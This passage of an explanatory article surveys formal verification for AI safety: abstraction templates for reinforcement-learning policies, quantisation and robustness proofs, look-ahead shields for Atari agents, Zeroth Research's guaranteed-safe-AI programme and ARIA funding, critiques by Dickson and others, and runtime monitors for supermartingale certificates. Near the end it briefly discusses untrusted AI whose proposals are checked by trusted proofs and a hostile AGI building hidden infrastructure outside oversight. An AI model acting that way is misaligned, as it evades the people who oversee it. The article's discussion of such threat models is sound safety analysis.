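The choice of template can decide whether the proof succeeds. In one of the tasks, cruise control, a policy accelerates or brakes a car that follows another car, and a bad state is one where the gap has shrunk to zero. Bacci and colleagues tried three templates:

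- **Rectangles** bound each variable separately. Suppose the rear car is between 0 and 30 metres along the road and the front car is always 25 metres ahead of it. The rectangle allows 0 to 30 for one and 25 to 55 for the other, which includes a collision that can't happen.
- **Octagons** also bound sums and differences of variables, so they keep track of the gap. But they track the cars' positions on the road too. These grow for as long as the cars drive, so the new sets never fall inside the old ones.
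- **A custom template** for this task bounds the gap and the difference in speed but ignores absolute position. With this one, the sets stopped growing and the proof went through.

The other two tasks were to keep a ball bouncing and to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. All the policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The tool proved that all 11 bouncing-ball policies and 20 of the 22 cruise-control policies were safe, taking at most 300 seconds for each. For the pole, it proved four of six policies safe when they acted every 0.001 seconds and three of six when they acted every 0.02 seconds.

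When the team added a small error to the cruise-control sensors, the number of policies verified as safe fell from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe, but the method can't show this. It computes sets that are larger than the true ones, so a check may fail because the enclosure is too loose or because time ran out, and some of the other 17 policies may also be safe.

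The starting conditions printed for cruise control also can't be quite right. They allow a gap of 30 metres with the rear car going 8 metres per second faster than the front one. The rear car needs about 32 metres to match the front car's speed when braking at 1 metre per second squared, so no policy could prevent a collision from there. The experiments presumably used other values.

The method's main practical limit is that someone has to design a suitable template for each system. It may also run forever because the sets keep growing. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Giacobbe did not co-author, applies templates to policies that choose their actions at random, and reports that more flexible shapes reduce the number of abstract states needed.

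### From real numbers to bits

These proofs assume the policy's arithmetic is exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Small devices often run quantised networks, which save energy and time by using whole-number arithmetic on perhaps 8 bits. Each layer rounds its results, and the rounding can change the network's decision.

Suppose a decision depends on whether a neuron's value exceeds 0.3, and the exact value is 5/16, or 0.3125. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/2 gives 0.5, which is above the threshold. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/4 gives 0.25, which is below it. With multiples of 1/8, the value is halfway between two candidates, and rounding up gives 0.375, which is above the threshold again. Adding one bit of precision changed the decision from right to wrong, and adding another changed it back.

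Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, studied how quantization affects robustness. A network is robust on an image if no change to the pixels within a set limit makes it mislabel the image. They constructed a small network that is robust on one input with one or three bits after the binary point, but not with two. A proof that the real-number version is robust, or that a version with more bits is, therefore doesn't guarantee that the version on the device is robust.

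They solved this by describing the device's exact operations, including every multiplication and rounding step, in a formula about bits and giving it to an SMT solver. A neuron adds up a long list of products. When the formula added them one at a time, which is the obvious encoding, the solver Boolector ran out of time on everything above 6 bits. When the team instead split each sum repeatedly into equal halves, which doesn't change the result, Boolector could handle 10 bits.

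They tested the method on a network with 890 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. The pixels have 256 shades of grey, and an attack could change each one by at most one or two shades. Of 300 images, 244 gave a result for every version of the network within the limit of 16 hours:

| Version | Correct labels | Robust | Real-number verdict wrong | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
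| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 28.3% | 18 min |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3.3% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.8% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.8% | 8 h 58 min |
| Real numbers | 94.7% | 91.4% | | |

The fourth column shows how often a proof or an attack found for the real-number network led to the wrong conclusion about the quantised one. The share of robust images never fell as bits were added, but some images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10.

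The 28.3 per cent at 6 bits overstates the hidden danger, because that version mislabels about 27 per cent of the images without any attack. Most of the disagreement probably reflects a loss of accuracy that ordinary testing would reveal. The 0.8 per cent at 10 bits is only two images, but ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal them.

In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100, then used the solver to find the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students identical except for gender. This difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits and rose to 22 at 6 bits. Accuracy tests missed this increase because the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

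The method didn't scale far. On a network with 2,238 neurons, it worked at 6 bits but ran out of time at 7. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) made the formulas smaller by removing cases that can't occur and giving each variable only the bits it needs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses abstraction to analyse the error that quantisation introduces.

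Larger computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. It also rounds, and the result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The paper argues that soundness for the real-number network is the wrong goal for a verifier.

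Tools that do reason about the deployed code are still weak. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 short programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one on 3 per cent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. By comparison, verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons.

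Verification is also harder for embedded devices because their arithmetic may differ from that of the computer used for verification. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) calls existing remedies, such as exact arithmetic and very wide error margins, far too inefficient for practical use.

### Shields with a short look-ahead

When a policy fails verification, one option is to leave it unchanged and add a shield, a component that blocks actions that would lead to a violation. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, tried this on Atari 2600 games. The rules of these games are encoded in machine code, so there are no equations to give to a solver. Their method needs only an emulator that can run a game forward from any state.

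Giacobbe and his colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, while others concern a single game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. They then checked seven agents trained with five well-known learning algorithms. The only randomness in the set-up was a short wait at the start, which gave 30 possible starting states. The game and the agent followed a single path from each state, so 30 runs covered every case and amounted to a proof for that set-up.

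The agents satisfied the property in only 72 of the 301 agent-property combinations. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, including the one about overheating, and only four properties held for all seven. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but none satisfied even half of the properties.

Before each move, the shield uses the emulator to check whether the agent's preferred action can be followed by a safe sequence of a fixed length. If not, it checks the agent's next choice, and so on down the list. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield lets the agent take its preferred action.

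With 18 possible actions, looking five steps ahead can involve almost 1.9 million sequences. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it starts with the agent's own plan and searches for alternatives only if that plan leads to a violation. In the worst case, the number of sequences still grows 18-fold with each additional step.

Giacobbe and colleagues shielded two of the agents with a look-ahead of five steps. Without retraining, both then satisfied every property whose violations result from recent actions, such as the one about overheating. But 26 of the 43 properties for one agent and 21 for the other failed in every run, with or without the shield.

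Many of these failures begin long before the shield can detect them. In *Bowling*, the player's throw determines whether the ball will miss all the pins, but the miss comes hundreds of frames later. By the time the miss falls within the shield's look-ahead, no action can prevent it. Similarly, if a car needed ten steps to stop and its shield looked only five steps ahead, each action would pass the check until a crash was unavoidable.

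Shields as first proposed don't have this weakness. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that designers derive them from a winning strategy in a game between the controller and its environment, so they permit only actions after which the controller can stay safe forever. Computing such a strategy requires a complete model, which the Atari games don't provide.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and trains additional networks to estimate dangers beyond the look-ahead. The shield therefore doesn't need a perfect simulator, which few physical systems have. But it relies on learned predictions, and a wrong one can let an unsafe action through.

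## Giacobbe's case for proof as a route to AI safety, and the objections

Giacobbe's own statements about AI safety are brief. In his 2025 talk abstract, he called neural certificates a "practically effective" approach to assuring the safety of software, control systems and systems that involve chance. A commenter on his Manifund funding page later asked which papers came closest to his plan for making AI safer. He replied that the plan builds on proof certificates and that interest in learning them was growing, and gave the papers on neural model checking and continuous-time supermartingales as examples. Zeroth Research, the non-profit he runs, makes the fuller argument.

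### Zeroth Research's thesis

In *Making Intelligent Systems Safe, with Mathematical Certainty*, Zeroth Research argues that safety depends on the interaction of many components across the whole system in which an AI operates. It distinguishes modelling risks, which come from wrong or overly strict assumptions about the world around the system, from alignment risks, which come from differences between what the system does and what its designer, user or regulator intended.

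Cruise control can illustrate both modelling risk and alignment risk. A modelling risk arises if a proof assumes that the car can always brake at 1 metre per second squared, because on ice it can't, and the proof no longer applies. An alignment risk arises if the specification only forbids hitting the car in front, because the policy could satisfy it by stopping in the middle of the motorway. The proof would be valid and its assumptions would hold, but nobody would want that behaviour.

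Zeroth Research proposes a three-phase workflow. Engineers first write a model of the environment and a formal specification, both open to audit. A learning algorithm then produces a policy and a machine-checkable certificate. After deployment, monitoring tests whether the system still complies and whether the model's assumptions still hold. The guarantees may be absolute or probabilistic.

The general version of this position is called *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors (2024) introduced the term for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that AI safety needs such an approach and that the main alternatives are inadequate. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Zeroth Research states more modest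 targets in *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*: supply chains, power grids, autonomous robots and avionics.

### Funding from ARIA

Most of the money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. Giacobbe leads a project at Birmingham in the programme's theory strand, "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active. Zeroth Research has a separate grant under the strand for building the software platform for maintaining models and checking certificates.

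The funding page gives ARIA's contribution as £1,168,007. Zeroth Research also sought donations there because grant payments on two existing projects were in arrears and it needed cash to pay salaries and bills on time. Manifund shows a donation of $128,000. The page names nine people at Zeroth Research, including Giacobbe, and five outside collaborators.

The programme's original plan included deploying AI in physical industries with quantitative guarantees, as a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots. ARIA has since dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA published a revised thesis in May 2026, and Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA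 said that existing tooling projects would keep their contracts, funding and objectives, so Giacobbe's work continues. But the programme's main demonstrations will now concern software, while much of his research concerns physical systems.

### Is testing enough?

Zeroth Research maintains that empirical evidence isn't enough, because tests only show that a system works in known cases. Simple statistics support a version of this claim. If a system passes n independent random tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean tests. Even then, the result holds only if real use resembles the tests, and an attacker will look for inputs that make the system fail.

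A recent project on ordinary software provides direct evidence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already testing these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that, while attempting the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that this testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

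In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that proof is useful for software but doubts that it can replace estimates for physical systems. Engineers estimate how likely a bridge or drone is to fail, mostly from past results, and Dickson argues that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a proof of its behaviour. The software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars underwent formal verification, which showed that internal bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

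This is a good argument against relying on proof alone, and Zeroth Research's own emphasis on the whole system supports it. But it doesn't show that testing is enough. Dickson himself says it is much less interesting to estimate that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time than to guarantee that it never will.

### Finding proofs for large systems

Zeroth Research says its biggest challenge is the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth of a state space as variables are added. A grid with ten values per variable has 1,000 points for three variables, 100 million for eight and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. The solver has to rule out a violation anywhere in that space. FOSSIL's published results stop at eight state variables, and a power grid has far more. Zeroth Research describes its results so far as preliminary and says the project will test the approach at scale.

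Claude's software proofs show that AI can find proofs about systems that people use. Claude proved properties of 239 small test programs, each of which passes an input to one of the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, within a model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. OpenNET reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions is about 600,000 lines long.

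The method divides the work between an unreliable learner and a reliable checker, as neural certificates do. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects anything they hallucinate and forces them to try again. Progress has been fast. In November 2025, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI could write code and prove it correct on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

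A proof can be possible even with a very large number of variables. A 64-megabyte input contains over 500 million bits, but programs have a structure that proofs can use. If a loop reads one byte at a time, a single invariant can cover every pass, however long the input is. A neural policy usually mixes all its inputs through thousands of weights, so the proof can't be broken into small steps in the same way. The physical system may also lack such structure if all its variables affect one another.

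Claude's results therefore support the idea that learning can find useful proofs, but they don't show that neural certificates will scale. They may also suggest another way to find certificates. A language model could propose a Lyapunov or ranking function, perhaps by combining functions for the separate parts of a power grid, and the solver could check it just as it checks a trained network. The solver would still have to check the whole system at once unless the proof could also be divided.

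Dickson predicted that AI would not give major help with formal verification against serious AI threats until it became superintelligent, if at all. He accepted that AI was likely to help with proving theorems, but objected that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm. Claude's proofs don't answer that objection, because programmers had written the code and the test programs before the proving began.

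### Can the world be modelled well enough?

Dickson's main argument is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Self-driving cars already use formal verification, but their models of the road are rough approximations, so no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. Biology is harder still, he argues, because predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation would also need detailed data about the body's starting state, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain.

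Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such models would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that it attacks a more ambitious goal than the proposals set. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens would require a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulation of a human body. Steve Omohundro, in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, added that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of verifying arbitrary ones, and that engineering disciplines already have formal models and rules for safe design.

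Other participants doubted that these models connect as neatly to fundamental physics as Omohundro suggested. One pointed out that engineers choose different approximations for each application and build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model. This practice weakens the case for a complete model of the world, but it also shows how verification can work without one. Neural abstractions already include such a margin for the network's error. A similar allowance can cover errors in the physical model, but somebody has to know how large those errors can be, because the proof fails without warning if the allowance is too small.

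Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspections.

### Monitoring a certificate after deployment

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It describes a monitor that observes a deployed system and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour contradicts the certificate. A supermartingale certificate's value only has to fall on average, so a single rise doesn't prove a violation and the monitor has to accumulate evidence.

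The monitor bets that the certificate is wrong, starting with a wealth of 1. At each step, it first chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 based on past scores. It then computes a new score W by taking the change in the certificate's value, subtracting the largest average change that the certificate's condition allows, and dividing by a constant that keeps W from going below −1. Finally, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. Sustained growth is therefore evidence of a violation.

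The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where the user chooses δ. While the condition holds, the wealth is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. The chance that it reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, by the same reasoning that bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20 and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the run lasts.

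The paper's example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops when it is within 1 unit. At each step it moves forwards by 0.01 or slips back by 0.01. On flat ground it slips with probability 1/4, so its distance x to the target drops by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is x, and its condition requires an average drop of at least 0.005. The robot takes 1,800 steps on average to arrive.

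Suppose the real ground has a hill between positions 7 and 3 that the model left out. The slip probability there rises to a peak of 1/4 + a at position 5, where a measures the steepness. A step forwards gives a score of −1/4 and a slip gives 3/4. The average score is zero on flat ground, where forward steps are three times as common as slips, and a at the peak.

With a fixed stake of 1/2, chosen here for simplicity, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On flat ground, a typical group of one slip and three forward steps reduces the wealth by about 8 per cent. If a = 1/4, the robot slips half the time at the peak and makes no progress on average. Sixteen slips and sixteen forward steps would then raise the wealth from 1 to about 19.3, and one more slip would set off the alarm.

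An alarm means that the certificate has failed, which isn't always dangerous. The hills with a = 0.1 and a = 3/4 violate the same condition. When a = 0.1, the distance still drops by at least 0.003 per step on average, so the robot arrives within 3,000 steps on average. When a = 3/4, the robot always slips at position 5 and never reaches the target.

In practice, the monitor divides its wealth among several betting strategies and keeps some in reserve for violations that begin later. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of using past scores to choose the stake: weighting all stored scores equally, giving more weight to recent scores, and giving more weight to scores from nearby states. On control systems with altered dynamics, the version that favours nearby states raised a valid alarm in 83.8 per cent of runs, compared with 29.7 per cent for equal weights and 28.2 per cent for recent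 scores. On 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, where the only requirement tested was that the certificate not rise on average, it raised an alarm in 43.1 per cent of runs, compared with about 11 per cent for each of the others.

The average scores can be calculated exactly for the control systems, so the team could measure how strong each violation was. A selection of the results shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm:

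| Change to the system | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, input reduced by 5% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, input reduced by 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The building and tank violations occur only in some regions, which is why comparing nearby states worked better. When the input to the linear controller was reduced by 5 per cent, every step violated the condition, but each version missed most of the runs because the effect was small compared with the random noise.

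Detection can also be slow. For the tanks at a burst probability of 0.45, the median delay was 28,507 observations. The paper proves that a persistent violation with an average score of ε triggers an alarm with high probability after a number of observations proportional to 1/ε². A violation ten times weaker may therefore take a hundred times as long to detect.

Monitoring therefore makes the third premise less demanding, because engineers can start with an imperfect model and learn from the deployed system when the model is wrong. But the monitor checks only the states that the system visits, and it raises an alarm after the violation has begun. Monitoring is useful when slow drift in a heating system invalidates a certificate, but it offers little protection if the first serious violation causes irreversible harm.

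### Writing down the intended behaviour

Someone still has to make sure that the specification expresses what people want. This is manageable for many controllers, such as those that must keep a car from hitting the one in front or a water tank from overflowing. But the example of the car that stops on the motorway shows how easily a requirement can be left out.

In Claude's software proofs, most of the specifications came from existing material. The project automatically converted tests into formal statements, and almost any programmer would agree that software shouldn't crash. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. Other requirements are unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that violates the implicit rules for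 how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A program can be proved free of crashes and still give one customer access to another's account. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

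General-purpose AI makes the problem much harder because its actions can affect almost anything. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so whether an answer is harmful depends on what people later do with it. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* described the same difficulty in pure software. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that its ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet would first require describing everything that could go wrong in every system it might reach.

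In that discussion, Omohundro proposed specifying the safety of the things that need protection instead of the AI's behaviour. For example, cryptographic keys must not leak, and hardware must not run without authorisation. An untrusted AI could also submit a design or a control action with a proof that it meets a specification, and a trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design or took the action. Another participant objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he considered the period before that infrastructure exists the most dangerous.

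Some researchers are trying to certify general-purpose models more directly. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, presented methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. According to its abstract, these methods give stronger guarantees about new cases than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Someone still has to define which conversations count as catastrophic.

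Giacobbe's research fits Omohundro's narrower proposal better than the goal of proving an AGI safe in general. If a general-purpose AI proposed a new controller for a power grid, a certificate could show that the controller keeps the modelled grid within its limits, whatever the AI's reasons for proposing it. The certificate wouldn't cover anything else the AI did, such as emailing the grid's operators.
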